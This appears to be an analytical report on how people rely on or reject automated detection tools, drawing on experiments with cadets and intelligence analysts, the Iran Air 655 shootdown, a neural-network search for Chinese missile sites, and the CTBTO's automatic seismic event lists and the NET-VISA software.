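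These percentages are easy to misread because each is a share of all rounds, including those in which the error could not occur. Nobody can follow wrong advice when the advice is right. If about half the rounds had wrong advice, cadets followed it in roughly 8 percent of those rounds and the public in roughly 18 percent.

The paper's regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI, gives nearly the same figures. It used only the 870 rounds with wrong advice. The predicted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). These rates are about double the percentages in the table, mainly because the denominator is smaller, and they are the better guide to what happens when an analyst receives a wrong flag.

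### Did people really reject so much right advice?

The figures for rejected advice look implausible when their base is changed in the same way. If the advice was correct in half the rounds, both groups rejected about nine-tenths of that correct advice, compared with about 28 percent in the experiment described in the first section.

Many of these participants may already have had the right answer, and so had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only advice that contradicted a person's first answer. The experiment should have produced about 520 easier rounds with AI advice for the cadets and 1,560 for the public. Advice that is as good as a coin toss contradicts half of all first answers, however accurate those are, so only about 260 and 780 rounds should have counted. The totals in the table are close to 520 and 1,560, so the count of rejections probably includes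 people who agreed with the AI all along.

If so, the similar rates could hide a real difference between the groups. Suppose first answers were as accurate as during practice, when cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent. Cadets would then have rejected about half of the correct advice that contradicted their first answers, and the public about four-fifths. First answers were probably less accurate under time pressure, so the calculation is only an illustration. But it shows that cadets may have been better than the public at accepting correct advice as well as resisting wrong advice.

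Even after this correction, both groups would have rejected right advice much more often than they switched to wrong advice. On the same assumptions, cadets whose first answer was right would have switched to wrong advice about 10 percent of the time, and members of the public about 35 percent. Experiments on fact-checking, discussed later, also find that people respond too little to machine predictions.

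Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people who keep their first answer may be confident in it rather than distrustful of the machine. Their comparison with human advisers supports this reading. Members of the public changed their answers in 12.1 percent of rounds with AI advice and 11.1 percent with human advice, while cadets did so in 6.5 and 6.1 percent. The paper's summary table gives higher rates, 23 percent for the public and 14 percent for cadets, but the public changed more often in both sets of figures. Participants were reluctant to change their minds whoever advised them, so calling this algorithm aversion is misleading.

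### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about warfare, decision-making and AI made the cadets better at resisting wrong advice, though they say they cannot prove it. The most obvious alternative explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft, as their practice scores suggest.

The difference between the groups remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude test of skill. Someone who guesses every time has an even chance of getting at least three right, so the adjustment probably removes only part of the difference in ability.

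Knowledge of AI does not seem to explain the result either. Cadets scored 0.41 on the background index, compared with 0.25 for the public, but in the regression this score did not predict who would follow wrong advice. If their education helped, it was probably not by teaching them what the index measures.

The groups also differed in ways unrelated to training. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, by which time AI had become far more familiar. Kahn and colleagues respond that the aircraft task had not changed and that most people's understanding of AI was still at an early stage. But they accept that the cadets' higher scores for AI background partly reflect greater exposure since 2022. Surveying civilian students in 2025 would have been a better way to address the difference in timing.

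The cadets also all attended an American academy, and 72 percent of them were men, while the comparison group came from nine countries and was 43 percent male. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, for a small amount of course credit, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious. A stronger test of training would be to train some randomly chosen cadets before the others and compare the two groups.

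Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to descriptions of the adviser as a further sign of good judgment. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7 and 11.4 percent). But the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate, so the cadets were responding to a claim about quality. Doing so is useful only when such claims are reliable, and a verification tool's test results may not hold for disguised sites.

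The experiment also does not test omission errors, which were the more persistent problem in Sandia's letter task. Participants had to judge every aircraft, and in rounds without advice they had no chance to revise their answer. The cadets' good results therefore do not show how thoroughly they would search an image that a machine had not flagged.

The finding is encouraging for a verification body because some people with a relevant professional education accept wrong advice less often than the public. But the experiment does not show whether a body that wanted the same result should change its training or its recruitment.

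### Iran Air Flight 655

Kahn and colleagues argue that rejecting a machine's output can do as much harm as accepting it. Their example is the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing everyone on board. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification.

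The official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), supports only part of that account. Aegis tracked aircraft but did not identify their type. In an endorsement attached to the report, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that identification was still a matter for human judgment. Aegis did have correct data, which showed the aircraft climbing steadily and sending only a transponder signal that both civilian and military aircraft use.

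The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew first labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". An operator then picked up a military signal that the crew associated with Iran's F-14 fighters and reported an F-14. Fogarty concluded that the operator had left his equipment trained on the airport area while the airliner flew away, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

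Shortly before the captain fired, a crew member began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had the same information on his screen, but he trusted the report and passed it on. The large screens the captain was watching did not show altitude. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Navy medical experts suggested that, under stress, the crew member had unconsciously made the evidence fit the attack he expected.

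*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history, explains the false report of a descent differently. The computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to an American jet descending towards its carrier. When the captain asked about the old number, the crew gave him accurate information about the American jet. Fogarty's report rules out a mix-up of tracks on the data link between the ships. But its timeline records that an operator briefly called up the old number and saw an aircraft 110 miles away travelling at 448 knots. This is close to the 445 knots the crew later reported for the airliner, which was actually flying at about 380. If Cox is right, the crew attached the machine's data on this point to the wrong aircraft rather than discounting it.

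Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crowe doubted that it settled the decision, because the aircraft was flying towards the ship, had not answered warnings and would have been considered a possible threat anyway. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal.

The machine gave no advice, so the disaster is a better example of people relying on each other's reports than of people rejecting a machine's advice. They relied on those reports even though the original data was on a screen in front of them. The same could happen in verification if an evaluation group reads an analyst's summary and nobody goes back to the image.

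Another American ship nearby, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft. According to Cox, the ship's commander saw the aircraft climbing steadily with no sign of a fighter's radar, and correctly judged that it was an airliner. He did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed its more advanced radar was giving its crew a better picture than his own.

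## Imagery analysts in US and NATO intelligence

Unlike Sandia's online workers and the West Point cadets, imagery analysts read images for a living. Their agencies have turned to machine search because they have more images than their staff can look at. In 2017 Robert Cardillo, then director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), announced that he intended to automate 75 percent of the agency's image analysis. The NGA produced 12 million images that year, along with 50 million indexed observations. SpaceNews reported that NGA officials had asked companies for software to take over repetitive image tasks, so that skilled analysts could spend more time on problems a computer cannot handle.

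This plan assumes that the repetitive part of the work can be separated from the difficult part. Trajectory Magazine's *Human-On-The-Loop* argues that software can automate the "GEO" in GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) but not the "INT", because working out what people are doing in a place takes context and judgment. That may be right, but analysts can only interpret what a person or software has already found.

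### Missile sites on the Chinese coast

Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) at the University of Missouri tested the finding stage in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* by comparing two ways of searching about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. Surface-to-air missile sites, used to shoot down aircraft, usually have four to six launch pads in a ring or semicircle around a command post. A public list already gave the positions of 14 sites in the area.

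Three students first searched all of it by eye. Each had spent 500 to 900 hours picking out features in satellite images for maps, but none had looked for missile sites before, so they received an hour's briefing and a set of example pictures. The search took them 40 to 80 hours each, with an average of 60. All three found two sites missing from the public list, which brought the total to 16.

The software narrowed the imagery in several steps to a set of candidate sites that a person could review. The researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns to recognise patterns from examples, on 94 Chinese missile sites outside the study area and on nearby ground without any. They ran it over 19.7 million overlapping squares of imagery and kept only those scoring at least 99 percent, since they expected a threshold of 50 percent to give far too many false alarms. Another program then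 grouped neighbouring detections into candidate locations, discarded isolated detections, and ranked the rest. According to *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (2020), a follow-up study, this left about 2,100 candidates. Together they covered some 135 square kilometres, or 0.15 percent of the original area.

Six other people reviewed the candidates. Four had never analysed satellite images, and the other two each had at least 1,000 hours of experience. A web page showed the candidates one at a time, strongest first, with a close-up beside a wider view. The reviewer pressed one key to accept a candidate or another to reject it, and the next one appeared. Reviewers could go back, because the researchers expected people pressing the same key repeatedly to make mistakes.

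| | Students searching by eye | Novices reviewing the list | Experienced reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Area each person examined (km²) | about 90,000 | about 135 | about 135 |
| Sites found, out of 16 | 12 to 15 | 13.75 on average | 15 each |
| Combined score (percent) | 90.0 | 89.9 | 96.8 |

The combined score falls if a person misses real sites or reports false ones. By this measure, novices with the software did as well as more practised students without it, and took 42 minutes on average. After allowing for some land the software had skipped, Marcum and colleagues calculated that the review was 81 times faster than the search by eye. The best of the students matched the experienced reviewers, finding 15 sites and reporting no false ones, but took 77 hours.

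### How people coped with 2,100 flags

The novices spent about 1.2 seconds on each candidate, and only about one candidate in 140 was a real site. They did not begin to ignore the tool, which Gastelum and colleagues worried users would do if a tool gave too many false alarms. Each of the four novices saw the same 15 real sites. The published percentages imply that together they rejected a real site only five times out of 60 and accepted a false one three times in more than 8,000 decisions.

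Several things probably made this easier than verification would be. A ring of launch pads is distinctive, so a brief look is often enough. The ranking put the strongest candidates first, so reviewers saw them while fresh. The job took an hour at most, whereas an agency's analysts might face such a list every day.

The two experienced reviewers' results deserve less weight than the novices'. One of the experienced reviewers was the paper's second author, who had prepared the briefing materials after studying the public list of sites that supplied 14 of the 16 right answers.

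Nobody could have found the sixteenth site by reviewing the list, because the grouping program had removed it. The neural network had detected the site with a score of 99.999 percent, but no neighbouring square scored above the threshold, so the program treated the detection as a stray. Someone who tested only the neural network would have counted this site as found. A verification body therefore has to test everything between the image and the analyst's screen, including rules that seem only to tidy up the results.

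In the formula from the Sandia section, h was 0.94 because the list contained 15 of the 16 sites, and a was 0.92 because the novices accepted 55 of the 60 real sites they saw. Nobody looked at anything off the list, so m was zero. Detection was therefore 0.94 × 0.92, or 86 percent, close to what the students achieved by eye. The software only saved time and did not help people find more sites.

For an agency with too many images, that is still a very large benefit. But when m is zero, human effort cannot recover a site that the software leaves out. If the list had contained only half of the missile sites, equally careful novices would have found 46 percent of all the sites and had no sign that anything was wrong.

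An agency could spend some of the saved time looking elsewhere. The students covered about 1,500 square kilometres an hour, so one person could search a random tenth of the area in around six hours. But that sample would miss a single hidden site nine times out of ten, so the hours would be better spent on places that other evidence points to, or where analysts know the software is weak.

The Missouri project had some weaknesses of this kind. The software skipped about 5.5 percent of the area, mostly thinly populated countryside, because the available images were too coarse. The students searched this land by eye and found no missile sites, but a state that learned of the gap could exploit it. The researchers also left 361 of the 2,570 valid sites in their worldwide collection out of the training examples because those sites were too large for the network's window.

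Specialisation has a similar drawback. A network trained only on Chinese sites was right on 98.2 percent of test images, compared with 96.8 percent for one trained on sites from around the world, even though it had far fewer examples. Marcum and colleagues attribute this to Chinese sites looking more alike, and suggest building detectors for particular countries. This is good advice for ordinary searches, but such a detector learns a country's usual design, which that country would avoid if it wanted to hide a site. The follow-up study trained separate detectors for parts of a site, such as launch pads and missiles, which may make a search less dependent on the overall layout.

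Marcum and colleagues were extremely confident that the area held exactly 16 sites, because so many people had searched it with such consistent results. The searchers' agreement is good evidence about sites of the familiar kind but much weaker evidence about disguised ones, since everyone had learned what to look for from similar examples.

### Radar analysts and a tool of known reliability

A missile site is fairly easy to recognise once something points to it, but many military images are harder. In *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) asked 12 expert analysts from the air force of Israel, which is not a NATO member, to find targets in airborne radar images. These look little like photographs and are difficult to interpret.

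Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, a mix of targets and distractors. In half of the blocks of images, red boxes marked the objects that a recognition system had supposedly identified as targets. The boxes were right 80, 50 or 33 percent of the time, and the researchers told the analysts which figure applied. For every block with boxes, the analysts also completed a block of mirrored versions without boxes, which measured their unaided performance on images of the same difficulty.

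| Boxes that were right (%) | Targets marked, with boxes (%) | Targets marked, without boxes (%) | Distractors marked, with boxes (%) | Distractors marked, without boxes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 71.0 | 57.6 | 27.3 | 17.7 |
| 50 | 68.6 | 69.1 | 23.3 | 23.6 |
| 33 | 52.4 | 65.9 | 20.8 | 25.8 |

The analysts marked more real targets but also more distractors with the best tool, and fewer of both with the worst. Setter and colleagues concluded that the tool changed how readily analysts called something a target but had little effect on their ability to tell targets from distractors. But the experiment had only 12 analysts, so it could easily have missed a modest change in that ability.

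Experts using the worst tool marked only 52 percent of the targets, when they would have marked about 66 percent on their own. Sandia's fuel-cycle experts had resisted being misled by incorrect boxes, but cooling towers in photographs are much easier to identify than vehicles in radar images.

The analysts may have lost targets because they concentrated on the boxes and neglected unmarked objects, which would be omission errors. Or, knowing that two boxes in three were wrong, they may have rejected some that were right, which would be algorithm aversion. Setter and colleagues counted boxed and unboxed targets together, so their results do not distinguish between these explanations. A verification body would need to distinguish them, because analysts who neglect unmarked objects need a reason to search them, while those who reject correct flags need a better tool or a better way of checking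 its flags.

In the missile search, fewer than 1 percent of the flags were right, compared with 33 percent for the worst radar tool. The novices still accepted more than 90 percent of the correct flags, probably because they could check them for themselves. A reviewer who can see a ring of launch pads has little need to know how often the software is right, but an analyst looking at an ambiguous radar image reasonably treats the tool's record as part of the evidence.

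### What a reliability figure should tell an analyst

Setter and colleagues recommend giving analysts valid assessments of a tool's reliability. This is difficult because the share of flags that are right depends on how common targets are. In the first section's invented example, 33 percent of the low-threshold flags were right when there were ten forbidden buildings among 100 images, the same share as for the worst radar tool. With ten among 10,000, fewer than half of 1 percent were right. A figure from a test full of targets would lead analysts to trust the tool far too much in a search where targets are rare.

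Setter and colleagues also suggest showing a confidence level for each flag. If high-confidence flags are right more often, analysts who accept them more readily will find more targets without marking more distractors. Operators consulted about automatic target recognition for JSTARS, an American airborne radar system, asked for numerical confidence ratings too.

The software's raw score would be a bad choice for this purpose. Every candidate in the missile search came from detections scored at 99 percent or higher, yet more than 99 percent of those candidates were false, so an analyst who read the score as the chance of a missile site would be badly misled. The agency would instead have to check past flags, work out what proportion at each score were real, and show analysts that figure. It would also have to repeat this for different kinds of terrain and target, and even then the figure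 would cover only sites that someone had already confirmed.

The JSTARS operators also wanted the display of the machine's detections to be optional. An analyst could then study the image independently before switching the detections on. But an analyst who dislikes the tool could leave them off altogether, so an agency would want to know how often analysts used them.

### American analysts and a count they could not trust

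Armed forces are adopting AI decision-support systems faster than researchers are studying their use. Kahn and colleagues write that the United States used such systems in the war against Iran and that evidence on how militaries interact with AI remains limited. The use of a system in a war does not by itself show how carefully anyone reviewed the targets it proposed.

In *The Devil You Don't Know*, Hood (2023), who works at NGA, drew on conversations with American intelligence analysts and managers who used AI systems. Some analysts enjoyed working with the systems, while others disliked them and avoided them whenever possible. Hood wrote that the US intelligence agencies had not yet had the return they expected from AI. He then ran experiments to find out what would make analysts and software work better together.

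In the experiment closest to verification, Hood recruited 75 analysts with a background in geospatial intelligence, of whom 47 finished. The analysts, who had about eight years of experience on average, had to count the four-door sedans in four blurry satellite images, some of which also showed similar-looking cars. They believed that an AI system had already counted the sedans with six algorithms, but Hood had drawn each count at random from a range centred on the right answer. The advice was therefore correct on average but could be well off for any single image.

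One group saw only the system's preferred count. The other saw a table of statistics for all six algorithms, which Hood called the more explainable version, and was told to pick the algorithm with the lowest values on two measures of how well it fitted the data. The analysts who saw the table made smaller errors, averaging 3.9 compared with 6.1 for the other group, a statistically significant difference.

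The statistics can hardly have helped analysts decide when to trust the machine, which is the usual argument for explanations, because they were as artificial as the counts and contained no information about the cars. The analysts who saw them also did not stay significantly closer to the machine's answer. Hood suspects that they worked harder. The table may also have given them a reason to do so. In the example that Hood showed participants beforehand, the six algorithms' estimates ranged from 4 cars to 26, which would give anyone good reason to count for themselves.

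If that is the explanation, an agency could get the same benefit more cheaply by showing analysts how much a tool's estimates vary. This would not help if the estimates were all wrong in the same way.

Hood measured reliance by the distance between the analyst's count and the machine's. But the machine's counts clustered around the truth, so a careful analyst who ignored the machine would still tend to give a similar count. Asking analysts for a count before showing them the advice would have distinguished reliance from agreement. The experiment also had no group that worked without advice, so it does not show whether the AI made these analysts' counts better or worse.

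### Letting analysts choose what they see

For his next experiment, Hood recruited 124 current and former business analysts and editors from NGA and asked them to count the errors in passages of text, again with a machine's count to consult. Half could choose either the single number or the table of statistics as the explanation, and Hood assigned one of the two to each of the others.

About 68 percent of those with a choice picked the single number, which counts against the assumption that analysts want fuller explanations. Those who chose the single number were about as accurate as people assigned the table, while people assigned the single number did worse. Hood concludes that having a choice may matter more for accuracy than having more explanation.

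Choice also made people much more likely to finish the task. Of the 62 people who were given a choice, 55 finished, compared with 28 of the 62 who were not. Hood assigned people to the groups at random, so differences between the people in each group are unlikely to explain this. The uneven dropout complicates the comparison of accuracy, because the people who finished without a choice may have been unusually persistent. If persistent people are also more careful, the experiment understates how much choice improved accuracy. Giving up on a survey is also different from giving up on a tool at work, where a manager may insist on its use.

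The experiments provide less evidence about whether analysts came to like the tool. Hood's monograph contradicts itself on whether the more detailed version increased or reduced dislike, so that result cannot guide display design. The monograph also tested choice on text, not images, so it is unclear whether an imagery analyst would benefit in the same way.

Two further experiments suggest that the way advice is displayed can affect decisions even when the advice itself stays the same. Hood asked 103 online workers, and later another 157, to decide whether to produce imaginary films, with recommendations from an AI system. The advice came in words ("likely") or in numbers ("75 percent"), and for some people the form switched after the practice rounds. People whom Hood had led to feel inexpert accepted more of the advice when the form changed, while those who felt expert were much less affected.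 By the figure Hood printed, the first experiment's result fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and a few tips about films would not have given participants real expertise. Still, an agency that redesigns its software could easily check whether its newer analysts accept more flags afterwards.

Hood recommends that managers standardise how their tools present advice and let people choose how much explanation they receive. These aims are in tension, but an agency could offer a few fixed formats and let each analyst keep the one they prefer. He also advises managers to measure both how often the software is right and how well people and software perform together. In the missile search, the second measure would count the sites that reach the final report, including any that the neural network detected but a later program discarded.

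## The nuclear test ban: analysts who correct an automatic event list

Imagery analysts can often decide how much to use a machine's advice, but at the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban, analysts correct software output as a routine part of their job. Every day, software produces a list of possible earthquakes and explosions around the world, and analysts delete the false ones and add any missing ones they find. The organisation keeps both versions, so its records show how much the analysts change the list.

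The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It is not yet in force, but the organisation preparing for it, the CTBTO, already runs more than 300 monitoring stations. They record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air (infrasound) and radioactive material. The CTBTO's International Data Centre in Vienna combines the vibration and sound records into lists of events.

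### From a tremor to the reviewed bulletin

When an underground explosion shakes the ground, software searches each station's record for signals that stand out from background noise, then works out which signals from different stations could have come from the same event. CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* describes three automatic lists, called Standard Event Lists (SELs), that are issued before any person is involved.

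| List | Ready by | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SEL1 | 1 pm | Signals from the primary seismic stations and the ocean stations |
| SEL2 | 4 pm | Infrasound, and records from auxiliary seismic stations |
| SEL3 | 6 pm | Data that arrived late |
| Reviewed Event Bulletin | Within 10 days | Analysts' corrections to SEL3 |

The 10-day target will shrink to 48 hours if the treaty enters into force. The software requests auxiliary records only for the times around events it has already listed, so analysts may later have less evidence for an event missing from SEL1.

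Analysts review every event in SEL3. They can delete it, correct its location, or add signals that the software left out. They also separate events that the software wrongly combined and merge those it wrongly split. Graham and Le Bras, in *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics*, list four stages of this work: a first pass, a "scanner" stage, a review and a quality check. Scanner is a program that suggests further events based on which stations pick up small events in which areas.

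Analysts also build events themselves when they happen to notice a strong signal that belongs to no event on the list, but as of 2020 they did not systematically search the remaining signals.

Every event the analysts accept goes into the Late Event Bulletin. The Reviewed Event Bulletin is the subset that meets fixed criteria, chiefly that enough primary stations recorded the event.

Software then screens the reviewed events for signs of a natural origin, such as great depth. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham expect it to screen out 32 percent of them. It does not consider another 35 percent because they are too small, lacks the data to judge 19 percent, and fails to screen out the remaining 14 percent. The screened bulletin therefore still contains about two-thirds of the events, mostly because the software could not judge them. This leaves states with many events to review, but keeping events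 that the software cannot judge is a sensible default for a verification body.

### How much the analysts change

Qorbani, Wang and colleagues report in *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO* that SEL3 contained 1,270,000 events from June 1999 to May 2023, or about 145 a day. Over the same period, the Late Event Bulletin contained 945,000 and the Reviewed Event Bulletin 760,000.

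These totals understate how much analysts correct the list, because analysts add events as well as delete them. *Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (Rambolamanana, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 20 percent of the events in the Late Event Bulletin were not in SEL3. If that share held throughout, about 756,000 SEL3 events remained after review, and analysts deleted or merged the other 40 percent.

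Other comparisons give higher rates. Between July 2018 and July 2019, 56 percent of SEL3 events had no counterpart in the Reviewed Event Bulletin, but some of those were real events too small to qualify. The first list, SEL1, is less accurate than SEL3. In *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026) examined 587,407 SEL1 events from 2013 to 2023 and could match only 42 percent to the Late Event Bulletin.

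Estimates of how many events the software misses also differ. In 2018–19, SEL3 lacked about 30 percent of the events in the Reviewed Event Bulletin, while Rambolamanana and colleagues found that it lacked 20 percent of those in the larger bulletin. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers matched events. Rambolamanana and colleagues used an identifier that stays with an event no matter how much an analyst changes it, whereas the 2018–19 comparison looked for shared signals. If an analyst rebuilt an event almost from scratch, it could count as found by the software under the first method but missed under the second.

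Analysts also add many events on very busy days. *Effects of stochastic and natural seismic noise* (2026) gives counts for 30 July 2025, just after a great earthquake off Kamchatka in eastern Russia. Analysts built between 21 and 30 percent of the events themselves, depending on the time of day, and developed the rest from SEL3.

There seems to be no published figure for the minutes an analyst spends on each event. *International Data Centre* (2012) comes closest. It estimates that analysts spend half or more of their working time on the smallest events, looking for a third primary station and checking a huge number of alternative solutions. In the search for Chinese missile sites, by contrast, novices dismissed a false candidate in about a second. At the data centre, checking a false alarm can take as much work as finding a missed event, so lowering the software's threshold would give analysts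 a lot more work.

Analysts who delete two events in five are not just approving the list. The list's frequent errors may help keep them alert, as false alarms seemed to in some of Sandia's experiments, though nobody appears to have tested this at the centre.

### How NET-VISA forms an event

Global Association, the software that produces SEL3, dates from the 1990s. It divides the Earth into a grid and works out which combinations of signals could have come from each cell. This produces many overlapping events, and the rules for choosing between them have many settings that are slow to adjust.

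A newer program, NET-VISA, grew out of a 2009 effort to interest machine-learning researchers in the problem. It searches for the set of events that best explains all the signals together, including those that are only noise. It works as follows:

1. It treats each signal as the possible first wave from an event and proposes an event that could have caused it.
2. It reassigns signals among the proposed events.
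3. It tries 100 random changes to each event's place, depth, time and size, and keeps the best.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, and drops events whose scores are too low.

The score compares two explanations of the same signals: either the event happened and caused them, or there was no event and they are noise or the trailing waves of something else. An event scores highly if the first explanation is much more probable.

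NET-VISA learns most of these probabilities from the analysts' work. Once a week it recalculates how signals normally behave, using the latest 60 days of the Late Event Bulletin. The developers chose 60 days after testing several periods. In those tests they weighted a missed event ten times as heavily as a false alarm, which is a policy decision, like the choice of a threshold.

The program also uses a map of past earthquakes. Some evaluators worried that a secret test might take place somewhere with no history of earthquakes, where the program would assign an event a low probability. The developers therefore gave every place on Earth a nonzero probability of an event. They also pointed out that the location of North Korea's 2013 nuclear test contributed only −12.7 to its event score of 821.5.

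In the 2013 data, the location part of the score ranged from −4.4 to −23.8, so an event in the least likely place would score about 19 points lower than the same event in the most likely place. That makes little difference to a large explosion scoring over 800, but it might matter for a faint one, and a state trying to hide a test would want it to be faint.

### Testing the new software with analysts

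The data centre began running NET-VISA alongside the old software in 2017. The table compares both programs' lists with the Reviewed Event Bulletin from July 2018 to July 2019.

| | SEL3 | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed events that the list contained (%) | 69.8 | 86.4 |
| Listed events absent from the reviewed bulletin (%) | 55.9 | 52.5 |

NET-VISA missed less than half as many reviewed events, and a slightly smaller share of the events it reported were unmatched. Moving a threshold alone cannot reduce both kinds of error.

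In two tests, analysts judged whether NET-VISA's extra events were real. In the first, two analysts examined 116 events that only NET-VISA had proposed, from three days that had already been fully reviewed. They accepted 42 (36 percent), although only six were large enough for the Reviewed Event Bulletin. The second test covered five days, and the researchers first removed the events that had come from scanning. The analysts then accepted 75 of 177 NET-VISA events, 33 of which qualified for the bulletin.

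Since January 2018, all the analysts have used NET-VISA after finishing with SEL3. They press a button to see events they have not yet dealt with, along with Scanner's suggestions. This makes NET-VISA an unusual second reader, because the first reading was itself a review of a machine's list.

### When the answer key began as the machine's list

Most of these error rates are measured against the analysts' bulletin, which is assumed to be correct. But the analysts started from SEL3, and someone who sees a proposed event may be more likely to keep it than to build the same event without a prompt. So comparing SEL3 with the finished bulletin probably makes SEL3 look more accurate than it is.

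The same standard can make a new program look worse than it is, because it counts a real event that no analyst noticed as a false alarm. Before the three-day test, all 116 of NET-VISA's extra events would have counted as false alarms, although 42 were real. Only about 5 percent of the 116 qualified for the reviewed bulletin, so the correction is much smaller for the events that matter most to the centre.

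NET-VISA also learns from the analysts' bulletin. If the analysts habitually overlook some kind of event, the program has few examples of it, and comparing its output with the same analysts' later work will not reveal the gap. Matching events between two lists is also uncertain. According to *Effects of stochastic and natural seismic noise*, the centre's rule for comparing SEL3 with the reviewed bulletin requires only one matching signal, so some matches may be coincidences.

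A better test is the International Seismological Centre's independent set of events whose locations are known to within 5 kilometres. For 2013, 93 of these events appeared in SEL3, NET-VISA's list and the analysts' Late Event Bulletin. Another 93 appeared only in NET-VISA's list, and eight appeared only in the bulletin. The analysts had missed many real events, but the comparison cannot show how many false events NET-VISA proposed, because the set contains only real ones.

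*Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) introduces an experimental successor to NET-VISA that works directly on the recorded waves. The paper reports similar results from a test in the western United States, where 51 percent of SEL3 events were real. Almost every event in the analysts' bulletin was real, but the bulletin contained only 9 percent of the events known to have occurred. Analysts at the centre therefore seem to make few commission errors, but an event's absence from their bulletin is weak evidence that nothing happened.

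Many of the missing events were probably too faint for the centre's widely spaced stations, or not obvious to a person looking at the records, so automation bias should not be blamed for all of them. There is no baseline for how many events analysts find without the automatic list. The centre could obtain one by having analysts occasionally build a day's bulletin from the raw signals before they see SEL3. It could also copy the seeded mammograms described earlier, by adding scaled-down signals from a known explosion to ordinary data and counting how often the event reached the bulletin.

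Another way to find missed events is to compare new records with the wave patterns of earlier events nearby. This method produced 2,763 candidate events that had little in common with the analysts' bulletin, and *International Data Centre* describes a review of 250 of them, chosen at random. From the 38 that were supported by six or seven stations, the reviewers built 11 new events. *Prediction of the Kamchatka July 29, 2025, earthquake* (2026) uses the same method to look for events that the centre may have missed in the ten days before the earthquake. Its claim to have found a way of predicting the earthquake is a separate matter. The method works only close to an earlier event, so it is better suited to aftershocks and known test sites than to a first explosion at a new site.

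### Removing false events before analysts see them

Cohen and colleagues, some of whom work at Israel's national data centre, want to spare analysts much of the work of deleting events. Their 2026 paper describes a tool that scores each SEL1 event by how well the station records match physical predictions. The tool's main innovation is to count a station's failure to detect an event as evidence. Global Association forms events using only the stations that detected something, while an analyst would ask why a sensitive station nearby had recorded nothing.

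If p is the probability that a given station would detect the proposed event, the score is:

Fit = sum of log p over stations that detected it + sum of log(1 − p) over silent stations + fit of the measured times and sizes

If a working station had a 95 percent chance of detecting an event but did not detect it, the station adds log 0.05, or about −3.0, to the event's score, which counts heavily against the event. A station that missed the event but had only a 10 percent chance of detecting it adds log 0.9, or about −0.1, which hardly matters. An analyst can look at the parts of the score separately and see why an event scored badly.

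Cohen and colleagues tested several versions on 61,658 events from a year not used to build the tool. They set each version to keep 95 percent of the events that analysts had accepted. A simple version without these measures of fit rejected 30 percent of the false events, and adding them raised this to 59 percent. A more complex model, whose decisions are harder to explain, rejected 72 percent.

If 42 percent of the test year's events were real, as in the full data, the 59 percent version would remove about 21,000 false events and 1,300 real ones. Each day, that is 58 false events and three or four real ones. This is worthwhile if analysts can still find the real events some other way. Placing low-scoring events at the end of the queue would be safer than deleting them, and if the centre did delete them, people would have to check a sample.

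The labels have the same weakness as before. Cohen and colleagues labelled an event real if it matched one in the Late Event Bulletin, so the tool learns to reject whatever analysts have wrongly rejected in the past. Events also counted as a match if they were within 5 degrees of each other, roughly 550 kilometres. A location that rough is useful for prompting an analyst but far too imprecise for choosing where to send inspectors.

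Cohen and colleagues deliberately left location out of the final decision, even though it would help predict which events are real. This choice is worth copying, because a state that learned which regions the software tended to dismiss could test in one of them.

### Who judges an event and who orders an inspection

The treaty requires the data centre to use both automatic processing and human analysis, but the centre's products are "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", which remain the responsibility of states (CTBTO, 2023). An analyst can therefore establish that something shook the ground at a certain place and time, while governments decide whether it was a nuclear explosion. The IAEA's staff, by contrast, draw conclusions about states themselves.

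States do not have to rely on the bulletin. Each can obtain all the raw data and ask the centre to screen events by the state's own criteria. Access to the raw data helps protect against omission errors, because a government with its own seismologists can find an event that the centre's software and analysts both missed. Governments without such experts depend much more on the centre's list.

Only a state can request an on-site inspection. It may base the request on the monitoring network's data, on technical information it has lawfully gathered itself, or both. The organisation's Director-General then asks the accused state for an explanation, and the state has up to 72 hours to give one.

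An Executive Council of 51 states must vote on the request within 96 hours of receiving it. Approval needs at least 30 votes in favour, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against. If the Council finds the request frivolous or abusive, it can make the requesting state pay for the preparations or suspend its right to ask again.

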